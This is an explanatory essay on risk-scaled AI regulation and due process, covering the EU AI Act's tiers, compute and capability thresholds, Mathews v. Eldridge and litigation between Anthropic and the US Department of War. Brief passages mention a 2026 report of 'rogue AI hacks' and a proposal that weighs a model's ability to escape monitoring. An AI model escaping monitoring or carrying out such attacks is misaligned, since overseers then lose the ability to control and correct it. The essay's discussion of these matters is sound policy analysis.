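# Controlling AI according to risk, and due process when AI causes harm

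## What it means to scale control to risk and to give due process

Risk-scaled control of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules that get stricter as harm becomes more likely, severe or irreversible. Lawyers also call it risk-based or commensurate governance. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sums up the principle in its public guide *Risk levels*: the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation. The vast majority of AI applications, such as spam filters and computer games, pose no particular risk and face few rules or none.

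Due process means fair procedure before an impartial decider, with notice, reasons, a chance to answer and a way to appeal. When something goes wrong with AI, a person whom a system has harmed can ask for it, for example after an error in a benefits decision. So can a firm that a public body accuses of causing harm or forbids to sell its model. A strict regulator that is careless about procedure will sometimes ruin the wrong firm, but hearing everyone at length before acting may mean acting too late.

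### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Harm is injury or loss that has happened.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly released model from an American company, such as Meta's Llama. The hazard is that the chatbot can give a wrong dose. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives a dangerously wrong dose in one answer out of 100,000. A clinic whose patients ask 1,000 questions a month should expect one such answer in about eight years, while a national health service with five million questions a month should expect fifty every month. The same model with the same hazard therefore poses a much greater risk in the health service. Harm comes only when a patient takes the dose, so a pharmacist who checks prescriptions lowers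 the risk without any change to the model.

*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of May 2026, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It doesn't specify how to combine them. Multiplying them ranks a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death, though many people would want stricter rules for the first. The definition also doesn't mention irreversibility. That appears later in the article, in the definition of a serious incident (an event grave enough to trigger a legal duty to report), where a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible.

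Risk is hard to quantify when accidents are rare. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, warn that a confident score can hide an official's doubts, and that the probability of some dangers cannot be reliably estimated. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, thinks this is true of certain AI technologies, for which nobody can calculate how likely the bad outcome is or how far it would reach. If Fry is right, a regulator who labels such a system "high risk" is judging how much to worry about it, and should defend the label as a judgement.

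### How regulators came to work from risk

Regulators of food, pollution and banks scaled control to risk long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Black and Baldwin point out that no regulator can enforce every rule in every firm at all times, so inspectors have always had to choose where to spend their limited time. A risk-based framework requires them to make that choice openly and give reasons for it.

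Risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when, according to Fry, policymakers were responding to complaints that over-regulation was burdening industry. Fry suggests that European meat inspectors took it up because of the mad cow disease scandal. In 2005 Philip Hampton, reviewing inspection for the British government, endorsed the frameworks of the environment, food, workplace safety and financial regulators and recommended the approach to all the others, and a statutory duty followed. Regulators abroad copied and adapted the approach. Australia's financial supervisor based its model on the Canadian and British ones, and Dutch and Indonesian supervisors then adapted the Australian version. The approach has a mixed record. After the credit crisis of 2007–9, many people thought risk-based supervision in Britain had failed to protect the public from the collapse of the banking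 system.

AI law also draws on other earlier models. Kaminski, a law professor, identifies at least four in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023): the heavily numerical risk assessment of American agencies from the 1960s to the 1980s, environmental review as a form of democratic oversight, the British method of allocating inspectors, and risk management inside firms. One legislator who promises a risk-based law may therefore mean a public review in advance, while another may mean a company's internal checklist.

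Black and Baldwin describe five steps in setting up a risk-based framework. The regulator decides what it is trying to protect, sets how much risk it will tolerate, assesses the hazards and their likelihood, scores or ranks each firm or activity, and allocates inspectors and money according to the scores. How much risk to tolerate is often a political decision, since ministers, the press and the public may tolerate less than the regulator does.

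Running the regime takes five further tasks:

1. detecting undesirable or non-compliant behaviour;
2. responding to it by developing tools and strategies;
3. enforcing those tools on the ground;
4. assessing whether they work;
5. modifying them if they don't.

With the medical chatbot, a health regulator might detect the problem through doctors' complaints, respond by requiring a pharmacist to confirm any dose, and enforce that rule through inspections. It would then count dangerous answers before and after the rule took effect, and revise the rule when the firm switches to a new model. Because AI changes so fast, a regulator who stops after enforcement will soon be applying rules to a product that is no longer in use.

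### Who raises the risk

The regulator has to know whose conduct to change before it can enforce anything. A risk-raising actor is anyone whose choices make harm from AI more likely or more severe, and several such actors are usually involved between the training of a model and someone getting hurt.

| Actor | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Developer (in EU law usually the "provider"), which trains or substantially modifies a model | Training data, testing, safeguards, and whether and how to release |
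| Downstream provider, which builds a model into a product | The choice of model, the design of the product, the instructions for use |
| Supplier of data, chips or cloud computing | Who gets these inputs, and on what terms |
| Importer or distributor | Whether a product enters a market and reaches customers |
| Deployer, which puts the system to use on or for other people | The task, the people exposed to it, the human checks around it |
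| User | What to ask of the system and what to do with the answer |
| Investor | How much money the developer has, and how much pressure to release early |
| State | The rules, and its own purchases and uses of AI |

The EU's general term for those with duties under the AI Act is "operator". In the European Commission's text, it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. It does not cover investors as such, or people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

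One firm can hold several of these roles. Tran's company in Southeast Asia chose the model, built the product and runs it, and Tran considers the company's liability relatively clear. The liability of the underlying model's American developer remains legally unsettled.

Control can also pass from one actor to another when a product changes hands. A lawsuit between Anthropic, an American AI developer, and the US Department of War produced unusually precise evidence of this. In the commercial version of its model, Claude, Anthropic can detect activity it considers harmful in real time and can sometimes intervene, but it can do neither in the version for the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that once the department has installed a model, the developer cannot alter it or shut it down, and that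 the limits on its use are purely contractual. The department tests each new model and decides when to install it. The developer could not comply with a law that made it responsible for monitoring such a deployment.

### Control before harm and redress after it

Testing, licensing, inspection and bans control AI before it causes harm, which lawyers call *ex ante* control. Redress after harm, or *ex post*, begins with an injured person and includes compensation and the correction of wrong decisions. Kaminski observes that risk regulation typically lacks any structure for compensating injured people. If the chatbot's owner pays a fine to the regulator, that money doesn't go toward the patient's hospital bill.

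Private law fills part of the gap with three kinds of liability. Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes them pay for harm that a defective product causes, and in EU law the claimant does not have to prove fault. Strict liability makes them pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Due process for the person harmed and the firm restricted

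Compensation doesn't cover everything an injured person may want. Someone who has lost a disability benefit or an immigration case wants the decision reviewed, and for that they need to know why they lost. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in public agencies, describes notices full of stock phrases and obscure criteria that may meet the legal minimum but leave the recipient understanding very little. AI could make this worse, because its decisions can be opaque and officials tend to defer to machines. It could also help, because a language model with access to the case record, the criteria and the specific findings can write an explanation tailored to the person.

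A firm under restriction needs similar protections, because a regulator can misread a technical test or act on a mistaken report. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), on the licensing of AI models in the United States, says a government meets the due process requirement by providing notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. The requirement applies only if the claimant already has an entitlement to lose. The Supreme Court ruled on that basis against David Roth, a lecturer whose university did not renew his one-year contract, and held that the university owed him neither a hearing nor reasons. By that reasoning, a developer whose licence the government revokes probably has a stronger claim than one who has only applied.

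In American constitutional law, these duties bind governments. A person wronged by a private company has to rely on the courts for fair procedure, or on a statute that requires the company to provide it.

### How much procedure is due

Government could not function if every official decision required a full trial. American courts use a test from a dispute over disability payments to decide what lesser procedure is enough.

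A man named Eldridge had received disability payments since June 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed the finding in writing, and his payments stopped after July. He could have asked for reconsideration and later for an oral hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that the hearing had to come before his payments stopped. The Supreme Court had required a prior hearing for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, with oral evidence, a chance to confront witnesses, a lawyer if the recipient wanted one, and a statement of reasons.

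Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, writing for the Court, told judges to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the public interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would take.

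Eldridge lost. On the private interest, Powell accepted that a worker might wait more than a year for a final decision, but disability payments do not depend on poverty, and a worker who eventually won would receive the missed payments. On the risk of error, the question was mainly medical, and doctors could address it well in written reports. The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Their figures for successful appeals ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which cases they counted. On the public interest, hearings on demand would be expensive, and deserving claimants might bear some of the cost.

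On a rough reading of the test, an extra safeguard is worth having if the drop in the chance of a mistake, times the loss from a mistake, exceeds the cost of the safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency uses AI to end 10,000 people's benefits, and that prior hearings would cut wrongful terminations by three percentage points, or 300 people. If each would have lost the equivalent of $10,000, the hearings save $3 million. They pass the test at $200 each, or $2 million in total, but not at $400 each, or $4 million. Powell would not have let this calculation settle the matter, since he wrote that financial cost alone does not control the answer. He also considered typical cases and set rare exceptions aside. That approach suits AI systems poorly, because they may do well on average and fail badly on unusual people.

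The test is a rule of American constitutional law. Elsewhere it is not binding, and its three factors are only a way to think about how much procedure a decision needs.

The requirements of due process apply to firms as well as to claimants. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated the firm a supply chain risk. They also told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this violated due process and was also unlawful retaliation for speech. The private interest was the firm's reputation and its right to compete for federal work. The risk of error was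 serious because the government's memorandum relied on a fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, which the firm could have corrected at once if anyone had asked. The public interest can justify acting first in a real emergency, but the government had not shown one. It owed the firm notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the restrictions took effect.

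Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on a parallel exclusion, which the department had made under a different statute. The judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) divided two to one against the firm. The majority found that the Secretary had not exceeded any statutory or constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Earlier in the case, the same court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the full court would probably rehear the case. The two rulings do not flatly contradict each other, because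 the statutes differ. But the courts plainly gave different weight to the firm's loss and to the government's claim of urgency, and Powell's three factors do not specify how much weight each should get.

### Why control and redress need each other

A country that relied on control alone would have to foresee every harm, and Tran argues that even highly sophisticated risk categories cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system. Under the AI Act, providers have to plan for misuse that they could reasonably expect and keep their safeguards as good as current technology allows, but a provider can do both and still hurt somebody. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* calls this residual harm, and the person who suffers it needs a remedy whether or not the provider broke a rule. The regulator also learns from each successful lawsuit over a wrong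 dose about a danger that its risk assessment missed. Kaminski counts the lack of such feedback among the weaknesses of the lighter forms of AI risk regulation.

Redress alone would also fall short. Damages cannot bring back a patient who died of a wrong dose, and a small firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what a court could award. Even a purely financial loss can cause harm that later payment doesn't repair. Eldridge was entitled to back payments if he won. But Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that the family had apparently lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession in the meantime, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

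When a hearing has to take place also depends on which harms can't be undone. Welfare recipients get a hearing before their payments stop because they may have nothing to live on while they wait. A suspected terrorist group gets one after the government has frozen its assets, because with advance notice the group would move the money. With a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, there can be strong reasons both for holding the hearing first and for acting first. A mistaken ban may drive away customers who never return to the developer, and a mistaken release may do damage that no later ruling can reverse. This is an argument for keeping the first restriction short and holding the hearing soon after it is imposed, since a pause of a few weeks is much easier to undo than either mistake.

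## Sorting AI systems by level of risk

Making rules stricter for riskier AI systems requires deciding which systems are riskier. Most laws do this by sorting systems or models into risk tiers. Those in the same tier carry the same legal duties because they seem to pose similar risk. With tiers, a firm can work out its duties before it builds anything, and inspectors don't have to argue every case from scratch. But nobody can observe risk directly, so legislators have to sort by something they can observe, even though it will sometimes mislead them.

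### What to sort by

| Sorting variable | Dangerous cases it brings in | Dangerous cases it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Simple software that makes important decisions, such as ranking job applicants | A general model with no fixed use, or a harmful use that nobody listed |
| Measured capability | A model that can help build a weapon, however little it cost to train | Abilities that the tests don't cover, or that appear once users add new tools |
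| Training compute (the number of calculations in training) | Models that are probably powerful, before anyone has tested or sold them | Small, efficient models, and cheap software in sensitive jobs |
| Developer size | Firms with many customers and the money to comply | A small laboratory with a powerful model |
| Number of people exposed | A modest error repeated across a whole population | A model that one malicious person uses to hurt many others |
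| Severity or reversibility | Rare disasters and losses that nobody can undo | Small losses that add up |

The same product can fall into different risk tiers depending on whether systems are sorted by use, number of people exposed, developer size or training compute. Tran's medical chatbot belongs in a strict tier if the criterion is use, even in the smallest clinic. The national health service's version matters far more than the clinic's if the criterion is the number of people exposed. The firm may be exempt altogether if the criterion is developer size. If it is training compute, the chatbot's tier depends on a model that another company trained.

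Of the six, severity is closest to what the public cares about, but people disagree about it even after an incident has happened. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, often rate the severity of the same incident differently because their information is incomplete. They recommend ranking harms by severity without assigning numbers. A ranking is easier to agree on, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether the worst harm is twice or a thousand times as bad as the next.

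### The levels in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sorts mostly by use, and commentators usually describe four levels:

- Banned practices include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet.
- High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight.
- Systems with transparency duties include chatbots, whose users must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine, and software that makes deepfakes.
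- Minimal-risk systems are all the rest.

A system can belong to two of these levels at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is a machine.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law, when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval before sale, as many medical devices do. The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections.

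The Act classifies AI systems by how they are used, so the same software can fall into different risk levels. An employer who uses software to read workers' emotions from their faces generally breaks the law, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. A shop that uses the same software on customers is operating a high-risk system.

Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format could qualify, but software that scores the applicants could not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The developer decides whether the exception applies and must write down its reasons before selling the system.

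The European Commission can add uses to the list within the eight areas, but it must consider, among other things, how many people a system could harm, how dependent they are on the outcome, and how easily someone could correct or reverse it. Exposure and reversibility therefore influence the EU's levels mainly when officials revise the list, and a hiring tool with fifty applicants a year is on the same level as one with five million.

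### General-purpose models

A list of uses works badly for a model that can write a poem, screen a CV or look for security flaws in a bank's software. The Act therefore has a separate class, outside the four levels, for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications).

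This is a rebuttable presumption, which means the Commission accepts it as true unless the developer disproves it. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. At the same time, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria such as test results, the number of users, and the size and quality of the training data. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a large effect on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The compute threshold is therefore a starting point for judging capability, and the scheme can still work if the threshold overstates or understates what a model can do.

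### The California and New York tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the compute threshold ten times higher and adds a test of the developer's size. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly capable model that others can adapt) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, and "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue together with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have additional ones.

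When New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, the bill's test was whether a developer had spent over $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that adopted California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers who meet the thresholds must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

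The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, and a state can verify revenue from a firm's accounts. But revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no product yet could train the world's most capable model and stay out of the upper tier. A spending test would cover such a firm, although spending is harder to audit and the price of compute keeps changing.

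Even when a developer meets both tests, the law may not cover everything its models do. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, one of the largest developers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill that the governor had vetoed, called this gap a mistake.

### Estimating training compute

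Outsiders can estimate a model's compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those "active" ones.

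Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is about seven times the EU's threshold and 72 per cent of California's, so it is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but does not count as a frontier model under California's.

The formula covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. If reinforcement learning and other later training added another 39 per cent to that compute, the total would pass 10²⁶ and California's definition would apply. An outsider who knows the model's size and its data may still not know how much later training it received, so a regulator needs the developer's records when a model is close to the threshold.

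### How well compute tracks capability

Legislators chose compute because for years more of it reliably produced more capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, questioned whether compute alone is enough, stating in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more out of each operation.

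A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the California and New York definitions, however capable it is. If Anthropic had trained even one larger model, it would remain a frontier developer and keep its company-level duties, but the duties for each new frontier model would not apply to most of its releases. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of them, but it will also become outdated. If, hypothetically, the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and with less than the EU threshold soon afterwards.

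Users of LessWrong, an internet forum, immediately debated the consequences. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov's figures are guesses, but he is right about what "most" allows. If the most dangerous abilities still appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold can identify those models for a while, but it will miss later copies that need less compute to train.

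Lowering the line can bring in too many firms. A federal bill that Anthropic had drafted would set it at 10²⁵. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that this would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier. Sacks and backslashN worry about opposite errors, and both errors grow as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, because more firms can afford to cross any fixed line and models below it can do more.

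OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such metric. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital cites Kaplan's example of three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems.

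Compute remains useful for deciding which developers to examine first. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested, and large training runs leave traces in chip purchases and electricity bills. The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. This approach suits an initial screen better than California's fixed definition.

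### Developers' own capability thresholds

The alternative is to test what a model can do. Several developers have published safety frameworks listing in advance the abilities that would be too dangerous without strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To check whether a model is close to having this ability, testers can ask novices to carry out simulated steps towards a biological weapon, some with the model and some without, and compare the groups' success rates.

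Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in a commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

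Two thresholds are better than one here because they allow stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. A model that helps a novice repeat known work needs filters on its answers and protection against theft. If a model helps an expert invent something new, the result could defeat vaccines and detectors designed for existing threats, so the case for withholding the model altogether is stronger.

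Capability thresholds have two weaknesses as a basis for law. The developer writes the threshold, runs the test and has a financial stake in the result. The tests are also becoming less useful. A developer often justifies a release by showing that its model fails some task that a dangerous model would have to pass, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few such tasks are left. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a model passes every test, the evaluator knows that it can do at least as much as the hardest test requires, but not how much more.

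Anthropic's proposal, as Radar Digital summarises it, takes into account a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI already does. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. This access would do more to address the conflict of interest than to fix the shortage of hard tests.

### How experts rank the risks

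Before setting thresholds, a regulator has to know which risks need them. The largest recent attempt to find out is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

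The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. Each rated the severity of only those within their expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and firms add no new safeguards and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts.

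| Risk | Mean severity without new safeguards (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less |

Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With new safeguards, five remained above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

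Averages leave out much of what a regulator needs to know. The experts thought dangerous capabilities were far more likely than false information to lead to catastrophe, but the two are only 0.05 points apart in mean severity, so sorting by the mean would put them side by side.

The percentages may be unreliable. Saeri and colleagues note that the experts were not trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The definition of catastrophe also includes both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, though the deaths would be much worse. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, but it covers kinds of risk rather than products. Power centralisation and unemployment come from the way a whole industry develops, so sorting individual systems will do little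 about them.

The panel was clearer about responsibility, assigning the most to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. This supports having a tier for the models themselves as well as tiers for their uses.

### Why expected loss cannot set the tier alone

A single figure, the probability of a loss times its size, would be a convenient replacement for all these variables. In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20,000 people a year, at a cost of 500 euros each, and a general-purpose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 1 trillion euros.

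| | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 20,000 × €500 | €10 million |
| General-purpose model | 1/10,000 × €1 trillion | €100 million |

On these figures, the model's expected loss is ten times larger. An auditor can check the 20,000 by reviewing a sample of applications, but nobody can check the 1 in 10,000, because in almost every year nothing happens. The model's tier would therefore depend on the number the regulator knows least about. If the true chance were 1 in 200,000, the expected loss would be 5 million euros and the model would rank as the lower risk. If it were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be a billion euros.

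Expected loss also treats the two kinds of harm as interchangeable. The tool's victims can appeal and receive compensation, and the employer can correct the software next year. No company could pay a trillion euros, and some of the losses that sum represents might be irreversible. This favours controlling the model even more strictly than the tenfold difference suggests. But the tool's harm is certain, and it may fall mostly on one ethnic group or on disabled applicants, in which case valuing each rejection at 500 euros leaves out the wrong of discrimination.

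A monetary cut-off would make the problem worse. If the strict tier began at 50 million euros, it would not cover the hiring tool. If it began at 5 million, it would not cover any of ten vendors with 2,000 wrongful rejections each, though together they would harm as many people as the single tool.

The two systems also need different treatment. The tool needs checks for bias and a way to appeal, and the model needs testing before release and protection against theft. The EU places the tool in the high-risk level because of its use and the model in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities, so it avoids ranking them against each other. Expected loss is still useful within a class, for example in deciding which of two hiring tools to inspect first.

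### Misclassification, evasion and reclassification

Any set of risk tiers will misclassify some systems. A harmless system placed in a strict tier costs its developer money and may never reach the people it would have helped, while a dangerous one placed in a light tier may hurt people before anyone examines it. The EU leaves the first decision under Annex III largely to the developer, who has an interest in choosing the lighter classification. A national authority can re-examine that decision and order the developer to comply, and it can fine a developer who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The developer's written reasons help an inspector tell an honest mistake from deliberate evasion.

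Some firms will try to avoid a high-risk classification, and their methods will depend on which variables the regulator uses. A vendor can describe software that effectively chooses which applicant to hire as a mere aid to recruiters. A developer can stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations, or train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with far less compute. It can also use poor prompts and too little time when testing a model for dangerous capabilities. A company can split itself up to stay below a revenue threshold, which is why California counts affiliates. Regulators can make evasion harder by using two or three variables together, because a developer that reduces compute still has to account for the model's capability.

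A system can also change tiers when no one is trying to evade the rules. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a firm modifying a general-purpose model becomes the provider once its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, which is 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for the invented model above. Someone could use a tiny fraction of that compute to remove a model's safeguards, which can make the model much riskier.

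The lines between risk levels need revision too. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure as technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature. Models should also be able to move to a lower risk level, since one that led the field three years ago may now be ordinary. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new, detailed reasons.

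## Matching duties and sanctions to each level

Placing a system in a risk tier matters only if someone has to act differently as a result. Legislators can choose from only a few kinds of duty, ranging from a simple notice to an outright ban. Stricter duties are usually more burdensome, so a regulator should have better evidence before imposing them.

### The ladder of duties

| Duty | Evidence the regulator needs | Main cost | Risk that justifies it |
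|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Users or officials lack facts that would change what they do | Writing notices, giving away some trade secrets | Modest harm that informed people can avoid |
| Internal risk management | Systems of this kind can plausibly hurt people | Staff time, tests, records | Serious harm that the firm is able to find and fix |
| Outside testing | The firm's own tests may be poor or biased | Fees, delay, the security risk of giving outsiders access | Severe harm that the firm has a reason to play down |
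| Continuing supervision | The risk changes after release | Permanent inspectors and regular reports | Harm that appears with new users, tools or updates |
| Licence | One release could do grave damage, and tests can tell safe products from dangerous ones | Delay for every applicant, an advantage for large firms | Severe harm that nobody can reverse |
| Prohibition | No practical safeguard would make the use acceptable | The loss of every benefit | Intolerable harm, or a wrong in itself |

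The biggest change comes at the level that requires a licence. Below that level, a developer may release a product unless the regulator finds something wrong with it. With a licence requirement, the developer must first persuade the regulator to allow the release, which is attractive when one bad release could kill many people. But officials then need a reliable test, and there are fewer and fewer tests hard enough for the most capable models. Without such tests, officials will either refuse nearly every applicant or approve those who submit the best paperwork.

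A ban can rest more on a value judgement than on a measurement such as an error rate. For example, two new EU bans cover AI that makes sexually explicit images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

A regulator should usually start with disclosure and record-keeping for an unfamiliar product, because they cost little and produce the evidence needed to justify stricter duties. The exception is a product that could cause irreversible harm, since that evidence may not appear until the harm has happened.

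### A hiring tool under EU law

Take the invented hiring tool that wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants a year. It is high-risk under the AI Act, so its vendor will have to do the following:

1. identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the product's life;
2. check that the training data suit the purpose, and look for bias in them;
3. write technical documentation and instructions, and build in automatic logs;
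4. design the tool so that a recruiter can understand it, overrule it and stop it;
5. test its accuracy, robustness and security;
6. assess its own compliance, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database;
7. monitor the tool after sale and correct its faults.

The employer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the tool.

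The vendor assesses its own work at step six. Unlike many medical devices, a hiring tool needs no outside approval, although its errors can be just as hard for a customer to see. This is partly because of cost. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these add at most about 9 per cent to the price, but the figures are forecasts based on an early draft of the Act.

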